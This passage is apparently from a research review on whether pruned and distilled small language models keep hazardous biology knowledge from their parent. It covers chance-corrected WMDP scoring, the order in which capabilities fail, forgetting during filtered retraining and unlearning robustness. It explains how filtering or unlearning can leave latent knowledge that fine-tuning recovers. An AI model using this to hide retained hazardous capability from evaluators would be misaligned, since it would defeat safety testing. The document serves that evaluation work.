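For factual knowledge the evidence is mixed. In the table above, scores in the General column, which includes TriviaQA, vary by 14.5 points, compared with 59 for code. *Revisiting Large Language Model Pruning using Neuron Semantic Attribution* (2025) found that the choice of calibration text hardly affected scores on SciQ, a set of science exam questions, but strongly affected scores on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions. None of these experiments varied how much hazardous biology the calibration text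 contained. The code results are a poor guide to the effect of doing so, because code looks very unlike ordinary web pages, whereas virology shares most of its vocabulary with medicine and general biology. Leaving hazardous biology out of the calibration text is a sensible precaution, but there is no evidence that it removes the knowledge. Scoring weights on hazardous text to choose which ones to delete is a different technique and has to be tested separately.

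### Scores straight after the cut

Xu, Lu and colleagues also measured Llama 3.1 8B immediately after removing about half its parameters with each method. They averaged eight multiple-choice tests, on which random guessing would score about 34.4%, so raw averages make the damage look smaller than it is. A fairer measure is chance-corrected retention:

$$R = \frac{\text{student} - \text{chance}}{\text{parent} - \text{chance}}$$

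On a four-option test, this is (student − 25) / (parent − 25). A student that guesses scores 0, and one that matches its parent scores 1. The last column applies this formula to the averages that Xu, Lu and colleagues report.

| Method | What it removes | Average score | Chance-corrected retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpruned Llama 3.1 8B | Nothing | 74.0% | 100% |
| Nvidia's depth pruning | Layers | 35.4% | 3% |
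| Nvidia's width pruning | Channels | 37.9% | 9% |
| FLAP | Channels and attention heads | 42.3% | 20% |
| Sheared LLaMA | Channels | 59.2% | 63% |
| Wanda | Single weights | 67.0% | 82% |
| SparseGPT | Single weights | 67.5% | 84% |

Sheared LLaMA's figure is not strictly comparable, because that method learns what to remove while it continues to train the weights.

Before retraining, a student made by removing whole layers or channels performs close to chance on everything, including questions about everyday tasks. It would also score near chance on WMDP, but that score would be almost no evidence about hazardous knowledge in particular and wouldn't predict the student's score after retraining. In one case, width pruning raised perplexity on Wikipedia text from 9 to almost 37,000, and Xu, Lu and colleagues report that the same model recovered fully with a modest amount of retraining. Testing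 such students before retraining therefore shows little except how badly pruning has damaged the network.

Sparse pruning leaves a model that still works, so researchers can use it to see which abilities go first.

### The order in which abilities fail

Wang and Bagci (2026), in *Language model capabilities fail in a shared, predictable order*, ran the most systematic study of the order in which damaged models lose capabilities. They expected the order to depend more on what the model had learned than on how they damaged it, and they registered their predictions and pass marks before running most of the tests.

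The study tested eight instruction-tuned models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. Four were Qwen2.5 models of different sizes, and the others were Mistral 7B, Gemma 2 9B, Phi-3.5-mini and Llama 3.2 3B, which was itself made by pruning and distilling a larger model. The study damaged each model in seven ways. Four were random: adding noise to the weights, setting random weights to zero, silencing random neurons and removing random layers. The other three were compression methods that developers use: Wanda, SparseGPT and GPTQ, which stores each weight with fewer bits. All three used C4 as calibration text. No model was retrained afterwards.

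The 16 tasks included arithmetic, naming capital cities, copying a nonsense word, and standard tests of science, commonsense and academic knowledge. Wang and Bagci asked each in four formats. In the first, they compared the probabilities the model gave to a few candidate answers. In the other three, the model had to write just the answer, the answer inside a small structured template (JSON), or the answer twice with a comma between.

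For each task and format they computed the chance-corrected retention c at every level of damage d, then fitted one simple formula:

$$c_m(d) \approx \exp(-n_m\, h(d))$$

Here h(d) is the strength of the damage, which is the same for every task, and n_m is the fragility of task-and-format combination m. Doubling n_m squares the share of the score that survives, so if one task keeps 80% of its score, another that is twice as fragile keeps 64% at the same damage.

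The tasks failed in nearly the same order whatever the damage. Within one model, the task orders under two kinds of random damage had a median correlation of 0.90. The order under the three compression methods had a correlation of 0.875 with the order under random damage. Importance scores therefore changed how much damage a model could take but had little effect on what it lost first. Wang and Bagci used only one calibration text, so their result doesn't contradict the large effects that Xu, Xing and colleagues found. Those effects were largest in code and mathematics, where answers are long, and Wang and Bagci's order did not hold for long answers.

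Three properties predicted the order, and answer format was the strongest predictor. Under compression, the median fragility relative to choosing the right answer was 1.4 for writing it bare, 2.1 for writing it in the template and 6.5 for writing it twice. By the formula above, a model that keeps half its ability to choose the right answer keeps about 38% of its ability to write it bare, 23% of its ability to write it in the template and 1% of its ability to write it twice. Much of the loss in the last two formats comes from failing to follow the template rather than from losing the knowledge. At intermediate damage, 83% of the errors in the written-twice format broke the template, and 79% of those still contained the right answer.

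The second property was the undamaged model's margin on the task, which Wang and Bagci defined as the average gap in log-probability between the right answer and the best wrong one. Tasks with smaller margins failed earlier in every model. They propose that damage adds a random disturbance to each gap, and an answer survives as long as the gap is larger than the disturbance. If so, fragility should rise as a power of 1/margin, and they estimated the power at about 2. Halving the margin then makes a task four times as fragile, so if one task keeps 80%, a task with half its margin keeps about 41%. They label this analysis exploratory because they had already seen the data. General knowledge questions from MMLU had middling margins and were more fragile than the average task.

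The third property was how often the answer appears in training text. Nobody outside the companies has the models' training data, so Wang and Bagci counted each answer in Dolma, an open collection of 2.6 trillion tokens. Among the facts the model knew before damage, it lost those with rarer answers sooner. The median correlation between frequency and survival was 0.42 for capitals and 0.38 for SciQ. For codes the model only had to look up in the prompt, where frequency should not matter, it was 0.08. The effect was positive under all seven kinds of damage.

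These correlations are moderate. Squaring them shows that frequency accounts for about 15% to 18% of the variation in how long a fact survives, measured by rank. Wang and Bagci also compared the two ends of each scale. The share of ability that survived differed by 42 points between the easiest and hardest formats, 33 between the most and least secure tasks, and only 17 between the most and least common facts.

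The frequency of a question's answer matters, not the frequency of its subject. When asking for a country's capital, Wang and Bagci found that the country's frequency had almost no effect once they held the capital's frequency constant. They suggest this is why a 2026 study of eleven compression methods by Wu and colleagues, which grouped questions by subject, found knowledge about obscure subjects relatively well preserved. But they did not re-analyse that study's data.

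Four of the registered tests failed, and two matter here. In the first, Wang and Bagci tested long answers in four models, using step-by-step mathematics, code, instruction following and function calling. Only 10 of the 16 task-and-model pairs kept their place in the short-answer order, below the required 75%. Step-by-step reasoning became more fragile under pruning. An attacker who wants a written protocol needs a long answer, so the short-answer order is weak evidence about that case.

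Choosing an answer probably does hold up better than writing one, but the size of the gap depends partly on scoring. Wang and Bagci normally corrected written answers for lucky guesses when the question listed its options. When they set chance to zero for every written answer, choosing held up better than writing in only five of eight models, short of the seven they had required. When they instead counted any response that contained the right answer as correct, choosing held up better in all eight.

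### Why earlier studies disagree about facts and reasoning

Pruning appears to damage factual recall before it damages the ability to use information in the prompt. In *The Cost of Down-Scaling Language Models*, Jin, Clement and colleagues (2024) pruned models of 13 to 33 billion parameters with SparseGPT and measured how many weights they could remove before accuracy fell by 5% of its original value. For trivia questions with no help in the prompt, the limit was 30% of the weights on one dataset and 40% on another. When the prompt included a passage containing the answer, the limits were 50% and 60%. When the model had to follow a passage that contradicted what it had learned in pretraining, the limit was 70%.

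"The Cost of Down-Scaling Language Models" reports that pruning damages a model's recall of facts before its in-context learning, the ability to work from material in the prompt. The paper found the same pattern in smaller models trained separately, so a small model may know fewer facts however it was made.

Von Rad, Cao and Geiger (2026), in *UNICOMP*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They tested seven compression methods, including Wanda and SparseGPT, and reported that compressed models keep most of their knowledge but lose most of their reasoning ability. After Wanda removed half its weights, Llama 3.1 8B kept 84% of its original knowledge scores and 40% of its reasoning scores.

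Much of the disagreement comes from the tests. Jin and colleagues had the model write out each fact and counted only exact matches, so a model without that knowledge would score about zero. Von Rad and colleagues measured knowledge with multiple-choice questions and divided the pruned model's score by the original's without subtracting chance. Two of their three reasoning tests required written solutions. The table below corrects their scores for chance on MMLU, which has four options per question, and shows them alongside scores on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems with written answers, where chance is about zero. "2:4" means the method zeroes two of every four neighbouring weights, a pattern that some hardware can speed up.

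| Llama 3.1 8B, half the weights removed | MMLU score | Uncorrected ratio | Chance-corrected retention | GSM8K retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpruned | 61.4% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Wanda | 40.6% | 66% | 43% | 25% |
| SparseGPT | 48.3% | 79% | 64% | 48% |
| Wanda, 2:4 | 27.6% | 45% | 7% | 6% |
| SparseGPT, 2:4 | 28.3% | 46% | 9% | 12% |

With the correction, knowledge still survives better than reasoning in the first two pruned models, though by a smaller margin, and the difference disappears in the 2:4 models. A model with an uncorrected ratio of 45% is barely doing better than guessing, though it appears to know nearly half of what its parent knew.

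Wang and Bagci audited 20 published studies and could recompute 13 rankings of tasks by fragility. In nine of those rankings, the gap between tasks shrank, vanished or reversed when they corrected for chance or compared tasks in the same format. For instance, a layer-pruning study by Shrestha and colleagues reported that classification tasks kept 81% to 91% of their scores and generation tasks only 46% to 63%. Wang and Bagci's correction roughly halved that gap.

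Differences in scoring don't explain all the results. Jin and colleagues scored written answers the same way with and without a helpful passage, so a chance floor can't account for the difference. The choice of facts also affects measured fact recall, since a model can lose rare answers early and still name well-known capitals after heavy damage. Von Rad and colleagues found that calibration text explains part of the loss in reasoning. When they calibrated SparseGPT on mathematics and science problems instead of web text, accuracy on GSM8K rose from 36.9% to 55%, although some of the calibration text came from GSM8K.

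### Reading a WMDP score after pruning

None of these experiments measured hazardous knowledge, so any conclusion about it is an extrapolation from results on general knowledge. Specialist material on pathogens is much rarer in web text than the names of capital cities, which suggests that a pruned model would lose it early, but there are two reasons to doubt this. First, the rarity effect was the smallest of the three that Wang and Bagci measured, and it depends on how rare the answer is, so a question about an obscure virus doesn't count as rare if its answer is "bats". Second, the parent may know the subject well. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scores 72% on WMDP-Bio, so there is little reason to expect it to lose this knowledge much faster than other academic knowledge.

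WMDP also tests the ability that lasts longest, choosing the right answer from a set of candidates. Even the cloze version only ranks candidate answers, much like Wang and Bagci's choosing format, so a pruned model may pass either version after it can no longer write the answers. On SciQ, the correlation between rarity and survival was weaker when the model only had to rank candidates (0.18 to 0.28) than when it had to write the answer (0.30 to 0.45), so a multiple-choice proxy may miss the early loss of rare facts.

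A freshly pruned model may still choose correct answers when it can no longer write coherently, so a multiple-choice score is a poor measure of how much it could help an attacker. The score is still useful to a developer who wants to know what knowledge remains in the weights. A more dangerous mistake is to ask the pruned model to explain a hazardous subject, get a garbled response, and conclude that the knowledge is gone. The model may only have lost its ability to write coherently, which retraining could restore.

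The most direct evidence would be WMDP scores for a parent and its student. For example, the parent could be Llama 3.1 8B, and the student could be Llama 3.2 3B or 1B, or one of the Minitron models that Nvidia pruned from the 8B model. Meta's model card gives no hazard scores for its small models, so the following example uses the parent's real score of 72% and an invented score of 50% for a student.

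| Assumed score without any knowledge | Calculation | Retention |
|---|---|---|
| None (uncorrected ratio) | 50 / 72 | 69% |
| 25%, random guessing | (50 − 25) / (72 − 25) | 53% |
| 46%, always choosing the longest option | (50 − 46) / (72 − 46) | 15% |

The 46% figure comes from O'Brien and colleagues. An evaluator can't tell from the score alone how much the student relies on such shortcuts, so a score of 50% is consistent with retention anywhere from 15% to 53%. The cloze version avoids most of this problem.

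Retention is also unreliable when the parent scores near chance. The unfiltered Deep Ignorance model that O'Brien and colleagues trained scores 36.3% on the cloze questions, 11.3 points above guessing. Each point the student gains or loses therefore changes retention by about nine points, and with 1,076 questions the sampling error alone is about 1.4 points. Wang and Bagci used a task only if the undamaged model had at least 40% of the possible score above chance, which means at least 55% on a four-option test. Llama 3.1 8B meets that threshold on the full WMDP-Bio set, but the unfiltered Deep Ignorance model would not meet it on the cloze version.

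A WMDP retention figure means little without the same figure for ordinary knowledge. If the student in the example also kept 53% of its parent's MMLU score, pruning would have reduced its knowledge in general, with no special effect on biology. WMDP retention well below MMLU retention, on tests in the same format, would be evidence that pruning removed hazardous knowledge selectively. The evaluator would also want to test non-hazardous biology, since a student that lost all its biology would show the same gap.

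Wang and Bagci's results also suggest a way to predict which questions a pruned student will still answer correctly. They recorded which capitals and SciQ answers each model kept under random damage, and this predicted which ones it kept under Wanda, SparseGPT and GPTQ, with median correlations of 0.69, 0.71 and 0.58. Answer frequency was a much weaker predictor, with correlations of 0.23 to 0.37. An evaluator with access to the parent's weights could add random noise to them at several strengths, run WMDP each time, and list the questions the parent still answers correctly. This takes no training and no hazardous text beyond the benchmark. The method would first have to be checked against a real student, because Wang and Bagci tested it only on two sets of harmless facts and on compression that left the network's shape unchanged.

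## How much inherited knowledge survives retraining on filtered data

A pruned student may retain hazardous knowledge from its parent even after retraining on filtered text. None of the studies below measured hazardous knowledge in a pruned student. They used toy models, unpruned models, or pruned models tested on general knowledge, so their evidence is indirect.

### Why knowledge fades when the text never mentions it

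Filtered retraining removes knowledge of the filtered subject only through interference, the accidental damage that training on one subject does to knowledge of another. For example, when a model trains on a web page about poultry farming, weight adjustments that improve its predictions about poultry may also damage its knowledge of viruses, because facts about viruses share weights with everything else the model knows.

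Rosati and colleagues show how interference works in a model with a single weight θ, which gives θ as its answer to every question. Its loss is ½(θ − y)², where y is the correct answer, and the weight starts at zero. One training example, the harmful one, has an answer Y of either +1 or −1. All the others have the answer 0. With learning rate η, the harmful example moves the weight to ηY, and each later example multiplies it by (1 − η). After k later examples, the weight is

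$$\theta = \eta\,(1-\eta)^{k}\,Y$$

If η is 0.1, the weight is ±0.1 just after the harmful example and about ±0.0005 after 50 more examples. The model now answers almost exactly 0, so testing its answers would find nothing. But the sign of the weight still gives Y, so anyone who inspects the weight can recover the harmful example in full.

In this toy setup, the information that survives later training does not help an attacker recover the harmful example faster by fine-tuning. Suppose the attacker fine-tunes on that example with a learning rate of 0.1 until the loss falls to 0.01. By the formula Rosati and colleagues derive, this takes 18 steps if the example came last in training, and 19 if 50 others followed it or if the model never saw it.

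The toy model exaggerates the fading in one respect. All its examples contain the same question, so each later one directly changes the weight that holds the harmful answer. For a larger network, Rosati and colleagues use an approximation in which each later step multiplies the early example's effect by (1 − ηh), where h measures how strongly the loss on the later text depends on the weights involved. With η at 0.1 and h at 0.01, about 37% of the effect remains after 1,000 steps. If the later text doesn't use those weights, h is zero and the effect doesn't fade.

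Another experiment tested the order of training on Pythia-160M, an unpruned model with 160 million parameters. The amount of training on a target task stayed fixed, but its position in a stream of other text varied. The more text the model trained on after the task, the more fine-tuning it tended to need to relearn it. The experiment covered two harmless tasks, sorting news stories by topic and generating text from data.

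Retraining lowers the probability of words that never appear in the retraining text. At each position, the model gives some probability to every token in its vocabulary, and training lowers the score of every token except the correct one. The push on an absent token is tiny but always downward. Adam, the most common method for turning these pushes into weight changes, divides each push by its typical size, so a tiny but steady push produces a nearly full-sized step.

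Han, Song and Park (2026), in *A Deafening Silence*, measured how much forgetting this causes in unpruned models. They trained the models on new text while freezing different groups of weights to see which group mattered. For five models trained on Korean, most of the relevant weights were in the output embeddings, which set each token's score. Freezing the weights there that received the weakest pushes prevented 31% to 51% of the forgetting. Freezing weights with equally weak pushes in the body of the network prevented less than 3%.

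This kind of forgetting is probably small when a developer retrains on filtered English. In one model, forgetting was about 15 times greater after training on Korean than on mathematics, and the Korean text lacked far more of the tokens the model had used before. A filtered web corpus of a hundred billion tokens still contains nearly every common English token, and tokenisers usually split a pathogen's rare name into several common tokens. When Han and colleagues fine-tuned on English instructions, freezing the output embeddings prevented less than 3% of the forgetting in two of the three models and 12% in the third, which uses the same weights for its input and output embeddings. Freezing the feed-forward blocks prevented 28% to 45% of the forgetting but also reduced how much the models learned.

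### Behaviour disappears before the underlying knowledge

A model may stop using knowledge long before losing it. Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-Tuning of Language Models*, showed this with an artificial language whose grammar they knew exactly. Each symbol can expand into any of six interchangeable pairs of lower-level symbols, and four rounds of expansion produce a 16-token sequence. The researchers trained a small transformer on the full grammar, then continued training it on sequences that used only three of the six pairs for each symbol.

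The second stage resembles filtered retraining, because the text leaves out part of what the model knows and contains no penalty for using it. The model soon stopped producing the deleted pairs, and their share of the rules it used fell from half to almost zero. But when a deleted pair appeared in the prompt, the model still treated it as equivalent to the allowed ones and predicted the continuation correctly. It lost this ability only after orders of magnitude more training.

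Luo and colleagues attribute the two speeds to two kinds of weight change. With Adam, each step moves a weight by roughly the learning rate η. If every step pushes in the same direction, the weight has moved about ηt after t steps. If the direction is random, the movements partly cancel and it has moved about η√t. The number of steps needed to move a distance D is therefore

$$t_{\text{steady}} \approx \frac{D}{\eta} \qquad\qquad t_{\text{random}} \approx \left(\frac{D}{\eta}\right)^2$$

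Training on the filtered text steadily reduces the model's tendency to produce the deleted pairs, but it neither strengthens nor weakens the internal features that recognise them, so those change only by random drift. Luo and colleagues checked this at three learning rates. The time to lose the behaviour grew in proportion to 1/η, where η is the learning rate, and the time to lose the features grew in proportion to 1/η². Cutting the learning rate to a tenth would therefore make the behaviour last about ten times as long and the features about a hundred times as long.

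The researchers repeated the experiment with real text, training an eight-layer model on English and French and then on English alone. Well before step 100, the model stopped writing French, but its internal representation of French began to deteriorate only after about step 100. When they reintroduced French after the model had stopped writing it but before the deterioration began, the model recovered it immediately. When they reintroduced it later, the model relearned it much less well. English and Turkish, which share less structure, gave similar results.

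The figure of 100 steps can't be applied directly to a pruned student, because the bilingual model was tiny and its second stage left out an entire language. A hazard filter leaves out a small part of biology and keeps the medicine and general biology that share vocabulary and concepts with the removed text. The kept text could help keep the relevant features intact, but it could also interfere with them. Luo and colleagues also found the two separate speeds only in some cases when they tested code models of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. If the figure did carry over, the slow loss would begin early in retraining, since Nvidia's retraining of Minitron 8B took about 21,000 steps, judging by the batch size in its shorter trials.

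Weight decay, a routine setting that shrinks every weight slightly at each step, also erased the features in the toy grammar. It took about 1/(ηλ) steps, where η is the learning rate and λ is the strength of the decay. The usual settings are too weak to have much effect in retraining. With a learning rate of 10⁻⁴ and a decay of 0.01, erasure would take about a million steps, whereas retraining on 50 billion tokens in batches of four million takes 12,500.

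### Learning rates and spare capacity

Developers usually choose the retraining learning rate to protect what the model already knows. Xu, Lu and colleagues warn that a high rate after pruning can cause severe forgetting. Earlier work they cite found that restarting training at a high rate sharply reduced performance, and that warming up to only 10% or 20% of the original maximum largely avoided the drop. For each of their own runs, they tried five rates and kept the one with the lowest training loss in a short trial. Training loss doesn't measure whether the student remembers a subject absent from the retraining text.

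*Forgetting in Language Models* (Marek, Cho and colleagues, 2026) measured how the learning rate affects forgetting in models with six million parameters, trained on English and then on Spanish. Each run stopped at the same Spanish loss, so all the models had learned Spanish equally well. Lower rates caused less forgetting of English, but with diminishing returns. Below a certain rate, halving it doubled the number of training steps without further reducing forgetting.

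This fits the explanation by Luo and colleagues. If halving the learning rate η doubles the number of steps t, the damage from steady pushes stays constant because it scales with ηt. Random drift scales with η√t, so it shrinks. A low learning rate can therefore nearly eliminate the drift that destroys unused features, but not the damage from learning the new material.

How much inherited knowledge survives also depends on the model's spare capacity. Marek and colleagues cite estimates that a language model can store two to four bits of information per parameter, and they argue that a model close to this limit has to overwrite old knowledge to learn anything new. They trained one small model on 20 tokens per parameter and another on 17,000. The first could learn Spanish without losing English, while the second could learn Spanish only by getting worse at English.

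Among real students, Llama-3.1-Minitron-4B had about 21 retraining tokens per parameter, and Llama 3.2 1B had up to 7,300. Llama 3.2 1B also has only about 15% of its parent's parameters, so it could hold at most about 15% of what the parent could. When a model runs short of capacity, retraining favors knowledge that lowers the loss on the retraining text, and facts that never appear in that text do not help lower it. Filtered knowledge is therefore more likely to be overwritten in Llama 3.2 1B than in a lightly retrained 4B model. This extrapolates from models about two hundred times smaller than Llama 3.2 1B, and nobody has measured how close either student is to its capacity.

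### How long the advantage of a pruned start lasts

Xu, Lu and colleagues ran the most thorough comparison of pruned and random starts. They trained a parent model with the Llama 3.1 8B architecture on 200 billion tokens from DCLM, a large collection of web text. They then pruned it with six methods, two of them in two versions each, and retrained each student on 50 billion DCLM tokens that were not in the parent's training data. For comparison, they trained models of the same shape as the students from random weights, some on the same 50 billion tokens and others on all 250 billion used to train the parent and student.

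The table gives average accuracy for models with half their parameters pruned, on the same eight multiple-choice tests used immediately after pruning. Guessing would score about 34.4%.

| Pruning method | Random start, 50B tokens | Pruned start, 50B tokens | Random start, 250B tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's depth pruning | 60.7% | 64.4% | 66.2% |
| Nvidia's width pruning | 59.9% | 66.3% | 67.5% |
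| FLAP (channels and attention heads) | 57.7% | 66.5% | 65.1% |
| Sheared LLaMA | 58.4% | 65.9% | 65.3% |
| Wanda, 2:4 pattern | 61.5% | 66.7% | 66.2% |
| Wanda, any weight | 61.6% | 68.1% | 67.2% |
| SparseGPT, 2:4 pattern | 62.1% | 66.7% | 67.1% |
| SparseGPT, any weight | 61.9% | 67.5% | 66.3% |

With equal retraining, the pruned start beat the random start by 3.7 to 8.8 points in every comparison. With 250 billion tokens, the random start overtook the students made by Nvidia's two methods but not the FLAP student. Several of the other differences in the last two columns are too small to mean much. The sampling errors that Xu, Lu and colleagues give for the eight tests combine to an error of about 0.6 points on the difference between two averages. They ran each configuration only once, so the true uncertainty is larger.

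Xu, Lu and colleagues conclude that a longer run from random weights can match structured pruning (which removes whole layers, channels or heads) but not sparse pruning. FLAP, a structured method, is an exception. They take the difference between the two kinds of pruning as a sign that individual weights carry knowledge that extra training tokens can't replace. But in the sparse comparison, the model starting from random weights had to train with half its connections fixed at zero from the beginning. As they acknowledge, earlier research found such networks difficult to train, so this difficulty may explain part of the sparsely pruned models' lead.

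The lead over the random start shrinks with more retraining. They repeated the comparison for the four structured methods with retraining budgets of 10 to 500 billion tokens, and also pruned Meta's released Llama 3.1 8B. These are the results for FLAP, with the lead in brackets.

| Tokens of training or retraining | Random start | Pruned from their own parent | Pruned from Meta's parent |
|---|---|---|---|
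| 10B | 48.0% | 64.4% (16.4) | 66.3% (18.3) |
| 30B | 54.3% | 66.1% (11.8) | 67.5% (13.2) |
| 50B | 57.8% | 67.0% (9.2) | 68.3% (10.5) |
| 250B | 65.2% | 69.6% (4.4) | 69.4% (4.2) |
| 500B | 66.9% | 70.7% (3.8) | 72.1% (5.2) |

The paper's main table gives a lead of 8.8 points at 50 billion tokens rather than 9.2, because some scores differ slightly between its tables. With either figure, the lead nearly halves between 10 and 50 billion tokens and then shrinks more slowly. The randomly initialized model needed about 500 billion tokens to match the pruned student's score after 50 billion. The student pruned from Meta's parent was still 5.2 points ahead after 500 billion tokens, more than five times as many as Nvidia used for its students of Llama 3.1 8B.

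The other main factor is the pruning ratio. With depth pruning and 50 billion tokens, the pruned student's lead was 3.7 points when half the parameters were removed, 1.2 at 62.5% and 0.7 at 75%. At 81.3%, which left only two of the 32 layers, it was 0.2 points behind. The statement in the paper's abstract that the advantage nearly vanishes at the highest ratio applies only to depth pruning. With width pruning, the lead was 6.4, 8.0, 5.0 and 5.1 points at the same four ratios. A developer therefore can't assume that a student a fifth of its parent's size has inherited almost nothing.

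### Why a narrowing lead doesn't show that knowledge was lost

The pruned student's lead narrows because the randomly initialized model improves faster. In the FLAP runs, the randomly initialized model gained 18.9 points as the training budget grew from 10 to 500 billion tokens, while the student pruned from FLAP's own parent model gained 6.3. The student's average score never fell at larger budgets, so the shrinking gap isn't a sign of forgetting.

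The randomly initialized model could catch up because it trained on the same kind of text that had taught the parent. A hazard filter removes the text on hazardous subjects. If the study had filtered out a subject and then tested it, this model would have scored near chance on that subject at every training budget, apart from what it could infer from neighbouring subjects. The gap would then have equalled what the student had kept, and could have closed only if the student forgot it. Xu, Lu and colleagues filtered no subject from the retraining text and tested only general knowledge, so their results don't show how quickly the student would forget, or whether it would.

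One result suggests that knowledge can return after pruning appears to have destroyed it. A student width-pruned from the researchers' own parent model scored 22.8% on SciQ, a set of science exam questions on which guessing scores 25%. After 10 billion tokens of retraining, it scored 93.9%, close to the parent's 95.3%. A randomly initialized model scored 78.6% after 10 billion tokens and 91.1% after 250 billion. Much of the student's science knowledge therefore seems to have been latent after pruning.

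The retraining text was ordinary web text, which contains plenty of school science, so it may have retaught some of the facts as well as repairing the network. Text filtered to leave out a subject could only repair the network, and it isn't known whether that alone would bring back facts about the subject. But pruning had damaged all of this student's abilities at once, so much of what retraining fixed was probably general processing that the model needs to use its knowledge of any subject.

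### Abilities that retraining did not restore

Retraining doesn't restore everything a model lost in pruning, even when the retraining text covers it. In *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) studied Llama-3.1-Minitron-4B-Depth, the student model that Nvidia retrained after removing half of its parent's layers. They fine-tuned it further on answers written by an unpruned model, so that it would follow instructions, and tested it on multi-step tasks.

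The student scored 23.9% on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, which was 49% of its unpruned parent's score. On a set of short programming tasks, it scored 15.3%, or 34% of the parent's score. It also did badly on sums with single-digit answers, such as (7 + 5) − 6. The parent got 58% of these right and the freshly pruned model 13%, close to the 10% expected from guessing a digit. Shrestha and colleagues report that the student did not regain this ability after retraining and fine-tuning.

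They treat this as only suggestive evidence, because Nvidia's pruning ratio, data and choice of layers all differ from those in their own experiments. Their controlled tests, which removed 25% of the layers from several models, support the same conclusion. They fine-tuned all the weights of each pruned model on maths solutions written by its unpruned original, then tested it on GSM8K. Llama 3.1 8B's score rose from 0.9% after pruning to 51.5% after fine-tuning, compared with 79.3% before pruning. Qwen 2.5 7B rose from 2.1% to 65.2%, compared with 89.4% before pruning, while Mistral 7B reached only 11.3%, compared with 46.1%.

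Layer pruning can therefore do lasting damage to step-by-step work. If the same is true of biology, a student might still recognise hazardous facts but be worse than its parent at working through a procedure that uses them. The loss may not be permanent, since Shrestha and colleagues note that Nvidia reported stronger results for the same student after further training on mathematics, code and instructions. An attacker could also fine-tune a student for reasoning without hazardous text. These experiments cover only layer pruning, whereas many students are made by removing channels instead.

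### The teacher as a second route

Xu, Lu and colleagues retrained their students on text alone, whereas Nvidia, Meta and Mistral all used a teacher. A comparison by Muralidharan and colleagues suggests that the teacher can pass on a good deal that the pruned weights don't provide. Muralidharan's group made 4B models from Nemotron-4 15B in several ways, each with roughly the same amount of computing except where noted. Running the teacher takes extra computing, so the distilled students trained on 100 billion tokens and the others on 150 billion.

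| 4B model | Tokens | HellaSwag | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random start | 150B | 46.2% | 24.4% |
| Random start, longer run | 400B | 48.2% | 26.2% |
| Pruned from 15B, text only | 150B | 50.9% | 24.6% |
| Pruned from 15B, with the 15B as teacher | 100B | 51.0% | 37.8% |

On HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can pick plausible continuations, the pruned student scored 4.6 points higher than a model trained from a random start, and using the parent as a teacher added almost nothing. On MMLU, which tests academic knowledge, the pruned student trained on text alone did no better than the model trained from a random start, and both scored at about chance. Using the parent as a teacher raised the student's score by 13 points with two-thirds as many tokens.

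The MMLU result has at least two explanations. Pruning 73% of the weights may have destroyed the academic knowledge, which the student then relearned from the teacher's probabilities. Or the knowledge may have survived in a form that only retraining with the teacher brought out. A score at chance is consistent with both, and it is only weak evidence that a model this small lacks the knowledge. Even the longer random-start run ended near chance, although that model had presumably learned many facts.

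The comparison also lacks a randomly initialized model trained with the teacher, so the gain can't be credited to the teacher alone. In a shorter trial at the 8B size, inherited weights helped a student imitate its parent. After 1.8 billion tokens, the KL divergence from the parent's probabilities was 2.34 for a randomly initialized model and 0.37 for a width-pruned student.

These runs show that testing weights pruned and retrained without a teacher may underestimate how much knowledge a distilled student has. They don't show how much hazardous knowledge a teacher would pass on through harmless text, because none of the text was filtered for hazards. When a student has lost many layers, Muralidharan and colleagues recommend training it to match the teacher's internal activations as well as its output probabilities. This copies more of the teacher's processing of each document, including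 the features it uses to represent biology.

Distillation may also slow forgetting, because its objective is almost the same as one used to prevent forgetting. Marek and colleagues trained models on new material while penalising them for departing from the original model's probabilities on older text. The penalty was the forward KL divergence, which is also the usual distillation loss. It nearly eliminated forgetting in models with spare capacity. In one test, they fine-tuned the instruction-tuned Llama 3.2 1B, itself pruned and distilled from a larger model, to write code in a hardware design language. The penalty preserved its general knowledge even with substitute text in place of Meta's data, which is not public.

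The substitute text in that experiment covered a broad range of subjects. In filtered retraining, matching the teacher's probabilities would preserve the student's knowledge of everything except the hazardous subject, and would preserve hazardous knowledge only as far as it shares features with the rest. Hazardous biology shares many features with permitted biology, so some hazardous knowledge would probably survive, but nobody has measured how much.

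A parent can also pass on knowledge through the text it generates. Marek and colleagues found that Llama 3.2 1B Instruct, given only the marker that opens a document, writes passages that resemble its pretraining data. One of their first three samples began with the title of a medical trial. Developers can use such samples in place of pretraining data they don't have, but if the parent learned hazardous material, the samples could contain some of it. A developer who retrains a student on its parent's text therefore has to filter that text for hazards too.

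## Testing a small model for knowledge it does not show

A student that scores at chance on WMDP may still have latent knowledge, much as the toy model of Luo and colleagues still recognised the grammar rules it had stopped using. Anyone who downloads the student can fine-tune it, so the developer needs to know before release whether any of that knowledge remains.

A test on Llama 3.2 1B, which Meta pruned from a larger model, shows that a low score can be misleading. *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) uses TOFU, a set of facts about invented authors that researchers teach to a model and then try to remove. It measures extraction strength, which is how readily the model reproduces the removed text. Of four common unlearning methods, RMU left the lowest extraction strength, 0.150. After fine-tuning on a mixture of removed and retained text, the same model reached 0.792, the highest of the four.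 A model that had never seen the removed facts went from 0.069 to 0.073 under the same fine-tuning.

Those facts were planted by fine-tuning, whereas a student's hazardous knowledge would come from its parent's pretraining. *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (Chew, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compared the two kinds of knowledge in two vision-language models. Knowledge of planted facts collapsed within the first pass of unlearning, while knowledge from pretraining faded much more slowly. Tests on planted facts may therefore make removal look easier than it would be for a pruned student.

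### Two students with the same outputs

In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) ran the closest direct experiment on inherited weights, using Korean as a stand-in for the hazardous subject. They trained a model of 100 million parameters on two billion tokens, half English and half Korean. They also trained an "oracle", a model of the same shape trained only on the English half. The oracle is in effect a model trained from scratch on perfectly filtered data.

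Lee and colleagues then trained two students to match the oracle's output probabilities, using forward KL divergence on one pass through the same English and Korean text. One student started as the bilingual model, and the other started from random weights. Both matched the oracle almost perfectly, so they predicted the next token in Korean text about as badly as a model never trained on Korean.

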